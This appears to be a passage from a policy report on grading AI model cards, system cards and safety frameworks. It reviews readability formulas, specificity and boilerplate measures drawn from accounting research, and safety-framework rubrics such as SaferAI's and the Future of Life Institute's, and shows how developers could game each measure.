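Duffy and U'Ren ran the most thorough of these tests, for the US Navy, which was adding or revising some 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year. They rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test in three ways. One version replaced difficult words with familiar ones, another broke up the sentences, and the last did both. Making both changes lowered the passages from grade 11.5 to 5.5 on a military adaptation of the Flesch formula, although the writers had followed ordinary advice on clear writing and had not aimed at the formula. Navy recruits, most aged 17 to 20, then read one version each and took a test.

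| Experiment | Recruits | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Saw the questions, read the text, then answered | Easier words raised correct answers from 60.0 to 63.3 percent |
| 2 | 571 | Answered quickly with the text in front of them | Easier words raised the weakest readers from 26.0 to 30.7 percent |
| 3 | 124 | Filled in every fifth word of the text | No significant effect |
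| 4 | 244 | Read the text before seeing any questions | Easier words raised weaker readers' results by 13 percent, with almost no effect on stronger readers |

Improving the readability score by six grades had almost no effect in the first three experiments. A revision made a practical difference only in the fourth, where recruits had to remember what they had read, and only for weaker readers. The revision that helped was the change of vocabulary, which had changed the score least. Shortening the sentences had changed the score most but had no significant effect on comprehension.

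The formula still had some value as a predictor. When Duffy and U'Ren compared the eight original passages, readers gave fewer correct answers on those with worse scores, with a correlation of −0.70 in the first experiment. Hard texts tend to have long sentences and rare words, so a formula can often identify them, but shortening the sentences doesn't necessarily make a text easier.

Duffy and U'Ren distinguish reading to do something, such as looking up a setting in a manual, from reading to learn. A buyer who checks a card to see whether a model can handle Polish forms is looking something up, and simpler sentences made little difference for that kind of reading. A clerk who reads the warnings once and must remember them for months is closer to the readers in the fourth experiment, and might benefit from familiar words.

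Editing a text to improve its score can also make it worse. *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts* (Davison and Kantor, 1982) compared four texts written for adults with versions adapted for weaker readers. Some of the changes that would improve a formula score, such as splitting a complex sentence into its clauses, made the text harder to follow. The best adaptations came from people who had worked as conscientious writers without trying to hit a grade level. The paper analyzed the texts and did not measure readers' understanding, but experiments with readers suggest the same.

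*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes several experiments in which recall did not follow readability scores. In one, Charrow and Charrow rewrote the instructions that judges give to juries. Simplifying the words and shortening the sentences produced no better recall than the originals, and sometimes worse. A second rewrite concentrated on what each instruction meant. For example, the original required that negligence "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury", while the new version referred to a plaintiff who "actually helped cause his own injury". The full sentences both have 17 words and are full of legal vocabulary. The second rewrite hardly changed the readability level, but people remembered and paraphrased the instructions significantly better. In another experiment, Beck and colleagues clarified two children's stories by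 spelling out unclear references and connections. Third graders recalled the central points better, although the new versions scored a whole grade harder.

Splitting sentences often removes the words that join them. If a card says "The error rate rose. We retrained the model," the company may have retrained the model because of the errors, or the retraining may have caused them. Adding "because" would show which happened, but it would make the sentence longer. Anderson and Davison cite studies in which both children and college students understood such cause-and-effect pairs better when the connecting word was there. Safety documentation depends heavily on reasons, since readers need to know why a company thinks a safeguard is enough.

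Anderson and Davison also object to the statistics that made the formulas look strong. Formulas can account for 60 to 80 percent or more of the variation in how well readers do on different texts, but these figures come from averages over whole school grades and from texts of very different difficulty. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated one such study with seventh-graders and texts suited to them, the share fell from at least 80 percent to between 20 and 40 percent. Model and system cards probably also span a narrow range of difficulty, since most are technical prose for adults. A difference of a few points between two cards is therefore very weak evidence of which one people will understand better.

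Newer software has not solved the problem. *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (2025) uses eye tracking to measure how easily people read a text in real time, controlling for differences in content. Traditional formulas, modern machine learning systems and large language models all predicted reading ease poorly. A language model's readability rating from 1 to 10 therefore isn't necessarily better than a Flesch score. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) notes that the traditional formulas remain in use despite long-standing criticism.

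### The plain English rule and the case against Fog

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, instead set out principles of style. The rule in its *Plain English Disclosure* (1998), which took effect on 1 October 1998, requires companies that offer securities to the public to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of the prospectus, the document for investors, in plain English. Li lists six of the principles: short sentences; "definite, concrete, everyday language"; the active voice; tables or bullet points for complex material; no legal jargon or highly technical terms; and no double negatives. A program can check most of these, but it is much harder to check automatically whether language is "definite" and "concrete", the requirements that would rule out "may make mistakes".

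Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, studied prospectuses and annual reports from 1994 to 2009 and concluded that the SEC's plain English rule had a substantive effect on how managers wrote. The SEC had only encouraged plain English in annual reports, yet after 1998 firms were more likely to improve the style of these reports before issuing shares, and better-governed firms were more likely to comply. These findings don't show whether investors understood more, but they suggest that a style rule works best on companies that are about to raise money from investors.

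The SEC also considered using the Fog index to identify badly written filings. There was some reason to think this would catch companies with something to hide. Li calculated the index for 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004 and found that companies with lower earnings filed reports that were harder to read, though the effect was small. But bad news may simply be harder to describe, an explanation that *The Fog index in accounting research* (Efretuei and Hussainey, 2023) traces to the accounting researcher Robert Bloomfield. The paper reviews 126 articles and concludes that the main difficulty with the index is distinguishing a company that hides things from one whose business is complicated.

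AI developers could have the same problem. A company whose model failed a safety test has to explain the test, the failure and the repair, which takes longer sentences than reporting a pass. A company that ran a harder test and admitted the failure would get a worse Fog score than one that ran an easier test and passed.

Loughran and McDonald made the broader case against the index in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014). They define readability as the effective communication of information relevant to a company's value, and argue that both halves of the Fog formula measure it poorly. Sentence length is reasonable in principle but hard to measure in financial documents. The count of complex words is worse, because it consists largely of common business words such as "company", "operations" and "management", which are unlikely to confuse any investor. Words such as "developer",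 "evaluation" and "capability" would likewise raise the Fog score of almost any card, although anyone choosing an AI model for an office will have met them before.

Loughran and McDonald instead used the file size of the annual report, which they found outperformed the Fog index and which requires no analysis of the text. Critics have replied that file size reflects more than the file's language. One group proposed another formula, the Bog index, but Efretuei and Hussainey found only three accounting studies that had applied it. Li had already noted that a drawback of measuring length is that a longer document may simply disclose more. Loughran and McDonald later suggested, in *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), that researchers should aim to measure complexity instead of readability.

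Length would be a particularly bad way to score AI documentation. Penalizing longer cards would give developers a reason to leave out tests, and rewarding length would make CardGen's 4,000-word cards score higher than most cards that people write by hand.

Style measures sometimes agree with each other, which is some reassurance to a regulator. Tucker and Xia, in *Promise & Peril of Plain English*, found that mutual funds whose disclosures had short sentences and the active voice also tended to score as easier to read. They also found that disclosures became harder to read as funds became riskier, so the investors with the most to lose got the hardest disclosures to read. They want the SEC to use text mining to enforce its standards. A program that flagged the harder documents for a closer look would be useful whether the cause was evasion or the difficulty of explaining risk.

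### Using a formula as a minimum

The best argument for formulas is that the alternatives are expensive or unreliable. Duffy and U'Ren rejected formulas as a way of controlling how well people understand a text, but they explain why organisations adopt them. The Navy could not feasibly test readers on every page, and experts disagree when they rank texts by how understandable they are. A formula is cheap and gives the same answer to everyone who runs the same program. It also leaves a company little room to complain of favouritism.

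Very poor scores are informative too. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004), a defence of the formulas, describes 107 sets of instructions for fitting children's car seats. They averaged a tenth-grade level, too hard for about 80 percent of American adults, and a parent who fits a seat wrongly may lose a child. DuBay regards words and sentences as the first causes of reading difficulty. The experiments make that doubtful for most texts, but Duffy and U'Ren accept it when a reader doesn't know many of the words and the sentences are very tangled, provided the writer doesn't write to the formula.

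A readability formula is therefore best used in a rubric as a minimum, with no points for scoring above it. With Florida's 45 as the minimum, the warning at 99 and the Polish sentence at 80 both pass, so the developer gains nothing by changing "fourteen percent" to "some". On a sliding scale, that change would be one of the easiest ways to raise the score.

The minimum should apply only to the parts of a card that ordinary users need, such as intended uses and limitations. A technical file that only specialists in the AI Office will read hardly needs testing. The grader also has to use the same version of the same program for every card, set a minimum text length, and remove tables before scoring. Li removed tables from annual reports because the formulas are designed for prose, and system cards contain many tables.

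Developers who score just below the threshold will still be tempted to split their sentences to pass. Having a person read low-scoring sections is therefore safer than deducting points automatically, because a reader can judge whether a passage needs to be hard and can reject uninformative text even when it is easy to read.

Better still, the grader could test the section on a few of its intended readers, as Charrow and Charrow did with jury instructions. For the form-reading software, the grader could ask them to read the limitations and then say what they would do with a stack of Polish forms. The Navy couldn't do this for 400,000 pages a year, but a model card has only one limitations section, often just a few sentences long.

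## Scoring how specific or how repeated the text is

Accounting researchers have also built measures that depend on which words a company uses and where else those words appear. These take little more computation than a Flesch score and come closer to detecting generic and standardised text. But most of the evidence for them comes from companies that were not trying to score well on them.

### The formulas

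Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured specificity by counting the things a text names. Their program picks out seven kinds of item: people, places, organisations, amounts of money, percentages, times and dates. The score is

specificity = named items ÷ words

One of their examples is "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", which names two things in nine words and scores 0.22. If the company wrote that one of its regions depends on one supplier, the sentence would score zero.

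The warning that the model may make mistakes also scores zero. The sentence about Polish forms has 16 words and two named items, "fourteen percent" and "March", so it scores 0.125, or 125 items per thousand words. "Polish" doesn't count because languages are not among the seven categories, although a tax office in Warsaw would look for that word first.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, used the same count and added several others. The 10-K is the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the SEC. Three of their measures look for repetition and share one form:

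share = words in flagged sentences ÷ all words

They differ only in what flags a sentence.

| Measure | What the program counts | Median annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised wording | Words in sentences containing a four-word phrase that at least 75 percent of firms used that year | 29 percent |
| Year-to-year repetition ("stickiness") | Words in sentences containing an eight-word phrase from the firm's previous report | 67 percent |
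| Repetition within a document ("redundancy") | Words in sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in the report | 6 percent |
| Specificity | Named items per thousand words | 51 |
| Hard information | Numbers per thousand words, leaving out dates and section numbers | 18 |

Dyer and colleagues call the first measure boilerplate, but it detects only standardised text. It also flags a whole sentence for containing one common phrase. If three quarters of developers wrote "based on our own" somewhere in their cards, all twelve words of "Based on our own tests, the model misread fourteen percent of dates" would count as boilerplate, including the error rate.

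### Annual reports from 1996 to 2013

Dyer and colleagues applied these measures to 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 firms. The median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Sentences that a report repeated word for word took up 800 words in 1996 and almost 3,300 in 2013. Standardised text and text carried over from the previous year both roughly tripled, so both made up a growing share of the report.

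Specificity fell by about 0.74 named items per thousand words each year, after allowing for each firm's size, industry, debt, losses and several other features. That adds up to about 12 items over the period, against a median of 51. The trends were much the same in a constant set of firms, so they do not come from new kinds of company joining the stock market.

To find out what the extra words were about, the researchers used a program that groups words into topics by how often they occur together. They named each of the 150 topics based on its most common words. Three topics grew far more than the rest, and the growth in each followed a new rule.

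| Topic | Growth in median length | Rule behind it | Standardised wording | Named items per thousand words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value and impairment (what assets are worth now, and when to write them down) | 4,317 words | An accounting standard, in force from late 2007 | 36 percent | 19 |
| Internal controls (checks against error and fraud in the accounts) | 2,216 words | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, from 2004 | 87 percent | 26 |
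| Risk factors | 2,093 words | An SEC requirement of 2005 | 29 percent | 14 |

In the parts of the reports that did not respond to a particular rule, the median was 23 percent standardised wording and 54 named items per thousand words. So the text that companies added to comply was less specific than the text they already wrote, and the text on internal controls was mostly shared phrases.

Dyer and colleagues probably overstate their finding when they conclude that the three topics account for virtually all the growth in length. Together the three medians rose by about 8,600 words, while the median report gained about 27,000. The medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole, and a topic that fills many pages in a few industries and none in the others would hardly affect a median. Still, no other topic grew nearly as much, since the next fastest-growing, customer accounts,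 gained fewer than 600 words.

The timing also suggests that the rules caused the changes. Text on fair value hardly existed before 2007. Text on internal controls reached 3,900 words in 2006 and then fell to about 2,100, after a change in auditing standards let auditors combine two reports into one. The researchers also looked at 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which did not have to follow the SEC's rules on risk factors and internal controls. Those reports contained almost nothing on either topic, and this did not change over time.

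Some firms had little to report under the new rules, so Dyer and colleagues compared firms to which each rule mattered most and least. For risk factors, they sorted firms by share price volatility. Firms with volatile shares had already described their risks voluntarily and added relatively little after 2005. The large increase came from firms with stable shares, whose risk sections were more standardised, repeated more from year to year, and contained fewer names and numbers.

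Text on internal controls followed a similar pattern. Low-risk and high-risk firms added almost the same amount, and the low-risk firms' text was more standardised and repetitive, although it named more items. But on fair value, firms with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, added more than twice as much text as firms with few, and the wording of the two groups did not differ consistently. Firms seem to have felt freer to adjust the length of their fair value text to how much the subject mattered to them.

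An index that asks every developer the same questions is likely to produce the first pattern. The maker of the form-reading software has nothing to say about biological weapons, but it will write a paragraph anyway if the question carries points. Dyer and colleagues suggest cutoffs so that firms need not disclose what is immaterial to them. The equivalent in a rubric is to accept a one-sentence reason why a question does not apply, and to check that reason.

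### What specific wording does for investors and analysts

Dyer and colleagues describe how reports changed but do not test whether readers lost anything. Hope and colleagues did test this, for the risk sections of 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. To check the program's count against human judgement, they first had accounting students rate 95 risk sections for specificity. The correlation between the students' ratings and the program's was 0.51, which is well above chance, but a reader and the program would still disagree on many documents.

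The researchers then looked at share prices in the three days around each filing. They measured the size of the price movement and ignored its direction, since a specific risk can turn out better or worse than investors had assumed. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with a movement 0.08 percentage points larger, about a fiftieth of the 4 percent average. It was also associated with about 2 percent more unusual trading, though the statistical support for that result was weaker.

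These effects are small, but a test by Hope and colleagues makes it less likely that specificity merely stands in for some lasting feature of the firm. They matched each firm's specificity score from its 2006 report to its filings from 2001 to 2004, when the SEC did not yet require a risk section. The score was unrelated to price movements in those years.

Amounts of money and dates accounted for most of the effect of specificity, while names of people, places and organisations had no significant effect as a group. The link between specificity and market reaction appeared only among firms with no spending on research and development. Hope and colleagues use this spending as a sign of how much a firm could lose by telling competitors too much, and firms that spent more on research also wrote less specific risk sections. AI developers spend heavily on research, so the study offers the least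 support for companies like them.

The results for analysts are more striking but come from a smaller sample of 627 cases, all from the bank Morgan Stanley. Since 2007 the bank has made its analysts give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share as well as their main forecast. An analyst who understands a company's risks should set the two values far apart when the price is hard to predict. A wide gap went with a large forecasting error a year later for companies in the top fifth for specificity, but had no significant relation to the error for companies in the bottom fifth. The gap averaged 63 percent of the forecast price and was slightly narrower, by about 3 percent of that price, for companies with more specific text.

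The amount of numbers in a text may also explain part of what readability formulas seemed to show. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, point out that most researchers delete the numbers from a text before analysing it. They left them in and found that newspaper articles and company reports with more numbers used simpler words and had better Fog scores. Once they allowed for the numbers, most of the link that Li had found between profits and readable reports disappeared. In the invented pair, the sentence with the number scored worse than the warning, but in real business writing, a company with nothing measurable to report seems more likely to fill the space with long words.

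### Once writers know the formula

Hope and colleagues assume that a company can disclose or withhold specific facts but cannot publish misleading ones. This assumption is reasonable for firms that didn't know anyone was counting their dates and percentages. It is much less safe once a rubric is published, because companies adjust their wording when they know how a program will read it.

The best evidence comes from *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023). It estimated how much of a company's readership was automated by using the number of times programs downloaded its filings and how many of its shareholders were investors equipped with AI. Companies with more automated readers prepared filings that were easier for programs to process and toned down language that programs would classify as negative.

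Cao and colleagues used two events as natural experiments and found evidence that firms cut the measured negativity because of machine readers. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published work on word lists suited to financial text, which let anyone see which words a program would count as negative. In 2018 BERT appeared, a language model that interprets words in context. The adjustment was stronger among firms that needed to raise money and among those with a lower risk of lawsuits.

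This study is about tone, and nobody seems to have run the same test for specificity, which should be easier to manipulate. A company that drops a warning to sound more positive may face a lawsuit if the danger was real, while adding a date or a place name carries no such risk. The next table shows how little editing this takes. The last two sentences in the table are invented.

| Text | Words | Named items | Specificity per thousand words | Hard information per thousand words |
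|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model may make mistakes. Use it with care." | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "On scanned forms in Polish, the model misread fourteen percent of dates in our March test." | 16 | 2 | 125 | 63 |
| "In Dublin on 4 May, Acme warned that its model may make mistakes." | 13 | 3 | 231 | 0 |
| "Our 340 employees in 12 offices know that the model may make mistakes." | 13 | 0 | 0 | 154 |

The sentence from Dublin helps a customer no more than the warning does, but its specificity score is almost twice that of the Polish sentence. It gets no credit on the hard-information measure, which leaves out dates. But the sentence about offices scores higher than the Polish one on that measure because it contains two numbers, neither of which has anything to do with the model's mistakes. Requiring a good score on both measures would not solve the problem, because a writer could put both kinds of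 padding into one sentence.

The formula also lowers a text's score for including useful advice. If the company adds "A clerk should check every date" to the Polish sentence, the text grows to 22 words but still has two named items, so its specificity falls from 125 to 91. A developer who wants a high average would cut that advice and keep the employee count.

The repetition measures are just as easy to beat. A sentence no longer counts as copied from last year's text if the two share no run of eight words, or as redundant if the writer changes a single word. A language model can reword a whole card in seconds without adding a fact. Few firms had any reason to do this in the years Dyer and colleagues studied, so repeated wording was a fair sign that nobody had rethought the text.

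Drafting with AI can produce the same result even when no one intends to deceive. *When AI writes risk*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, warns that AI tools may lead companies to use fluent, comparable language that reflects changes in the business less closely. New wording would then not indicate new information.

### Moving the measures to AI documents

These formulas suit annual reports because there are so many of them. Dyer and colleagues had more than 4,000 a year on average, so one firm's choice of words had no noticeable effect on which phrases counted as standard. Only twelve companies have safety frameworks, and a phrase becomes boilerplate once nine of them use it. If one of the nine then rewrites its framework, the scores of the other eight improve without any change to their own text. A company that wrote an unusually clear definition would get a worse score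 as others copied it.

Templates cause a second difficulty. Standardised wording filled 87 percent of the text on internal controls, largely because the law was fairly specific about what companies had to say. The EU's training-data template will also standardise the wording of the summaries that follow it. A grader would have to remove the template's own words and any legal definitions before comparing the rest.

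The number of headings that match a template can depend on the formula used to compare them. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses two scores to compare the headings of a Hugging Face card with those of a documentation template. Five headings matched under a score that rewards exact matches of informative words, but only two matched under a score that gives more weight to how wordy the headings are.

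Repetition between versions means different things in different documents. In a safety framework, an unchanged sentence may be a promise the company has kept in place, and a reader should worry more about the sentences that have changed. In a card, it may be an old test result that nobody has updated. The formula cannot distinguish these cases, and it also misjudges honest updating. Suppose next year's card reads "On scanned forms in Polish, the model misread nine percent of dates in our March test." The program would flag the whole sentence as repeated because its first eight words are the same as before, even though the company reran the test and kept the wording so that customers can compare the results.

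Numbers also need context. "The model scored 96 percent" contains a named item, but it is uninformative until the reader knows which test was used, with what material, and what the score is being compared with. The seven categories also leave out much of what makes a card specific, such as the names of tests and datasets, the languages covered and the model version. System cards would probably score well anyway, because they contain many percentages.

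No published study appears to have applied the full set of formulas to system cards or safety frameworks. The closest work on AI documentation measures similarity. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, many of them adapted from earlier ones. On average, an adapted model's card was about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30 percent of the adapted models had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

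Laufer and colleagues think this shows that documentation is getting thinner, and they are probably right. But searching for a phrase that the tool inserts works only while the tool keeps inserting it. A short card may also be reasonable for a small change to a model that already has a long card, provided it links to the original.

Toma and colleagues measured similarity differently to judge the cards their program had written. They converted each card into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with the list for the original card, where a score of 1 would mean that both lists point in the same direction. The median was 0.9, yet the program had left the training datasets blank far more often than the original authors did. This kind of measure mostly reflects what a text is about, so two cards that report error rates of 4 and 40 percent in the same words would probably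 score close to 1 when compared.

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) found that more and more US companies disclose AI risks in their annual reports. They read the reports of 50 companies closely but did not measure boilerplate systematically, and they call for metrics of specificity as a next step.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to grade every passage on AI risk in 9,821 reports from UK companies as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A moderate passage names an area of risk without explaining it. A substantive one describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, 41.2 percent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8 percent in 2020, but only 4.3 percent were graded substantive. Of the reports that mentioned AI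 risk, most were moderate and about one in nine was boilerplate.

The 4.3 percent figure probably understates the share of reports that contain anything substantive. Each report received the grade that most of its passages had, so a report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones counted as moderate. Jaworski and Sutton treat the grades as approximate because the line between moderate and substantive is partly a matter of judgement.

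Their study also shows the padding problem in practice. It used the same three grades for passages about AI suppliers, and 64.5 percent of the reports that mentioned a supplier earned the top grade, compared with 10.4 percent of those that mentioned a risk. Jaworski and Sutton explain that naming a supplier already satisfies the requirement for a named system. A company could therefore score well by writing that it uses Microsoft's AI tools, without saying for what. A language model can apply a richer definition of specificity than a count of dates and names, but the score still depends on that definition.

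For AI documents, these measures are more useful for finding passages that a person should read than for awarding points. A grader could remove the template text, compute specificity separately for each section and start with the lowest-scoring sections. A limitations section with no number, date or named group deserves a close look, though it might turn out to be fine. For repetition, a comparison that marks every change since the last version would help more than a percentage. In the form-reading company's card, it would show that "fourteen" has become "nine", which is what the customer wants to know.

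## Writing criteria that generic text cannot meet

Whoever reads the flagged passages still needs a criterion for judging them, and its wording determines whether "The model may make mistakes" earns a point. Most experience with demanding criteria comes from groups that grade safety frameworks.

### SaferAI's grades for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

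Each criterion has its own checklist. One criterion covers risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To meet it, a company must state its tolerance for each kind of risk, expressed for example as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons. The graders then choose one of seven scores.

| Score | What the company has written on the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing |
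| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial coverage with few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

"We may" scores lower than "we will", because a framework should let outsiders know in advance what a company will do. This rule caught changes that counting headings would have missed. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and its scores on outside checks fell. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. In the next version, it changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates",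 and its score for that threshold also fell.

Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere had the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each of these commitments had already been published by at least one company, so impossible criteria alone do not explain the low scores. But 16 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers, and companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

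Generic text can earn only a little credit on this scale. A company that wrote one vague sentence on each of the 65 topics could expect to score about 10 percent, more than Cohere and the same as the Korean company Naver. On protecting models from theft, Amazon scored 74 percent for nearly three pages of detail that named its encryption standards, while xAI scored zero for saying that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

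Some of the criteria still encourage boilerplate. One, "tone from the top", covers whether leaders express a commitment to managing risk. xAI earned 50 percent on it, partly for describing particular dangers, such as loss of control, and partly for the sentence "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", which any developer could print. However strict the grader is, a criterion that rewards stated attitudes will lead developers to write sentences like this one.

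Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their method is that it assesses whether commitments are present, not whether they are good. A company could score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising audits by people without the necessary expertise. They also take promises at face value, so they can overrate a company that breaks them.

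They also disclose that SaferAI contributed to writing one of the frameworks it graded. That framework, from the United Arab Emirates AI company G42, came third with 24 percent. It scored 90 percent on having a risk committee and on outside audits. The graders were not necessarily lenient, and anyone can check their reasoning because they published quotations and an explanation for all 780 scores. But good advice on drafting may partly explain G42's lead over Google DeepMind and Meta.

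### Other ratings and why the rankings differ

The Anthropic score is out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and in February 2026 the company released a new version without the promise to pause development unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks. Seven experts grade each domain from A to F, choosing their own weights, and the institute averages the results.

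Anthropic still had the best grade for its framework, a B−, although the institute urged it to reverse the change on pausing. OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D. The institute told the first four to replace vague thresholds with measurable ones. Stelling and colleagues likewise found that most companies rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful.

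Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, although neither has published a framework. The institute says these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation, so they may be fair judgements about safety, but they don't measure a document. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that all seven experts found a framework mediocre or that they disagreed about it.

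A third approach is to grade quality directly. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators. The criteria are credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. To judge credibility, for example, graders consider how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, and whether it explains logically how each part contributes. A threshold that is too high should lose marks here but could score well with SaferAI.

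The drawback is that graders have less guidance. A framework gets an A if it "fully satisfies" a criterion and a D if it "partially satisfies" it, and Alaga and colleagues accept that the six grades may be hard to tell apart. They assign no weights and offer no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade might not know what to change. They suggest three ways to grade: a survey of outside researchers; a Delphi study, in which experts discuss their grades in a workshop and can then revise them; or an audit by someone with access to confidential information and key staff. Only the audit would reveal much about feasibility or empowerment, because a company can write "our safety team has the authority it needs" whether or not this is true.

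The choice of evidence can change the order of companies, as the scores for Google DeepMind and Meta show.

| Rating | What it covers | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The framework only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Company safety practice | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks domain | Safety frameworks | C | C− |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Six domains of company practice | C | D+ |

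Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments to model risks and to monitor released models, while Google DeepMind more often used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also count things like safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better. SaferAI used all public documents for its 2024 ratings, but later narrowed the scope to frameworks because a framework is a formal commitment and because companies that publish more would otherwise have an advantage.

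Meta's one-point lead is also too small to mean anything. On the four groups of criteria, Meta scored 23, 27, 20 and 15, and Google DeepMind scored 22, 21, 27 and 12. If safeguards, the third group, counted twice as much as each of the others, Google DeepMind would lead 21.8 to 21. A reader who cares about safeguards should look at that group's score and ignore the ranking.

### Criteria that ask for particular facts

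The training summaries that the EU requires are easier to grade strictly because most of their fields have a factual answer. Blankvoort and colleagues score the answer to each of their 242 questions as 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 otherwise, then multiply the score by a weight. Many of the questions leave little room for filler. A provider must list the languages in the training data, not just count them, give the month it last collected data, name the version of each large public dataset, and provide a contact address other than the one for general correspondence.

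In its document for the Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A criterion that checks only whether the field is filled would accept this answer, but Blankvoort and colleagues judged it neither relevant nor clear. The document scored 33 percent for transparency and 25 percent for usefulness. Microsoft had not labelled the document as the summary that the AI Act requires, although it closely followed the template. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss national initiative, scored 93 and 97 percent on the same measures.

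These questions also have a weakness, because many ask whether an answer is accurate and an outsider can seldom find out. For example, a precise but false end date for data collection would probably pass.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting the results of benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that assess whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their first goal was to avoid "superficial compliance", so they replaced vague prompts such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with questions about whether the question-writers had experience in the field and whether someone had independently reviewed the answers.

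Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one. To earn half a point on the criterion about what a score means, a company must explain whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would show this, justify them briefly and state whether it chose them before running the test. In a sample answer from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, would rule out expert ability.

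Companies may copy the wording of a model answer, but here this does little harm because they still have to supply their own threshold and their reason for choosing it. Readers benefit when every report presents these facts in the same form. A company that also copied the 60 percent threshold would have to justify it for a different test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 16 were met at least partly by one or more cards, and no card met the other seven. For instance, no card gave an example test question or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The companies wrote these cards before the standard existed, so the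 results show what developers left out when they had no such criteria to follow, but not how they would respond to the criteria.

### Five drafting rules

These schemes suggest five rules for anyone who writes a criterion, though each of them fails in some cases.

A criterion should name the required fact, its unit, and the test conditions. OpenAI's card for o3 shows why the conditions matter. On a test of virology skills, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which version it used, so its card would have earned full marks under a criterion that required only the format. A better criterion would also require an explanation of how the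 format might have affected the result. Writing such a criterion takes knowledge of the field, so it is harder for a general index than for a standard that covers one kind of test.

The grader should also ask whether a reader can tell, without looking anything up, that the sentence would be just as true with a rival's name in it. Microsoft's answer about following the law fails this test, since every company would say the same of itself. A useful sentence can still be true of two companies. Other firms may well use the same encryption standards as Amazon, but a reader would have to check to know that.

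A promise such as "We will stop training if the model passes this threshold" is valuable even though it could appear in any framework. For promises, the grader should instead ask what event would break them. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, and no event could break that statement. A shared legal definition would also fail the test of substituting a rival's name, but the company should not lose points for it.

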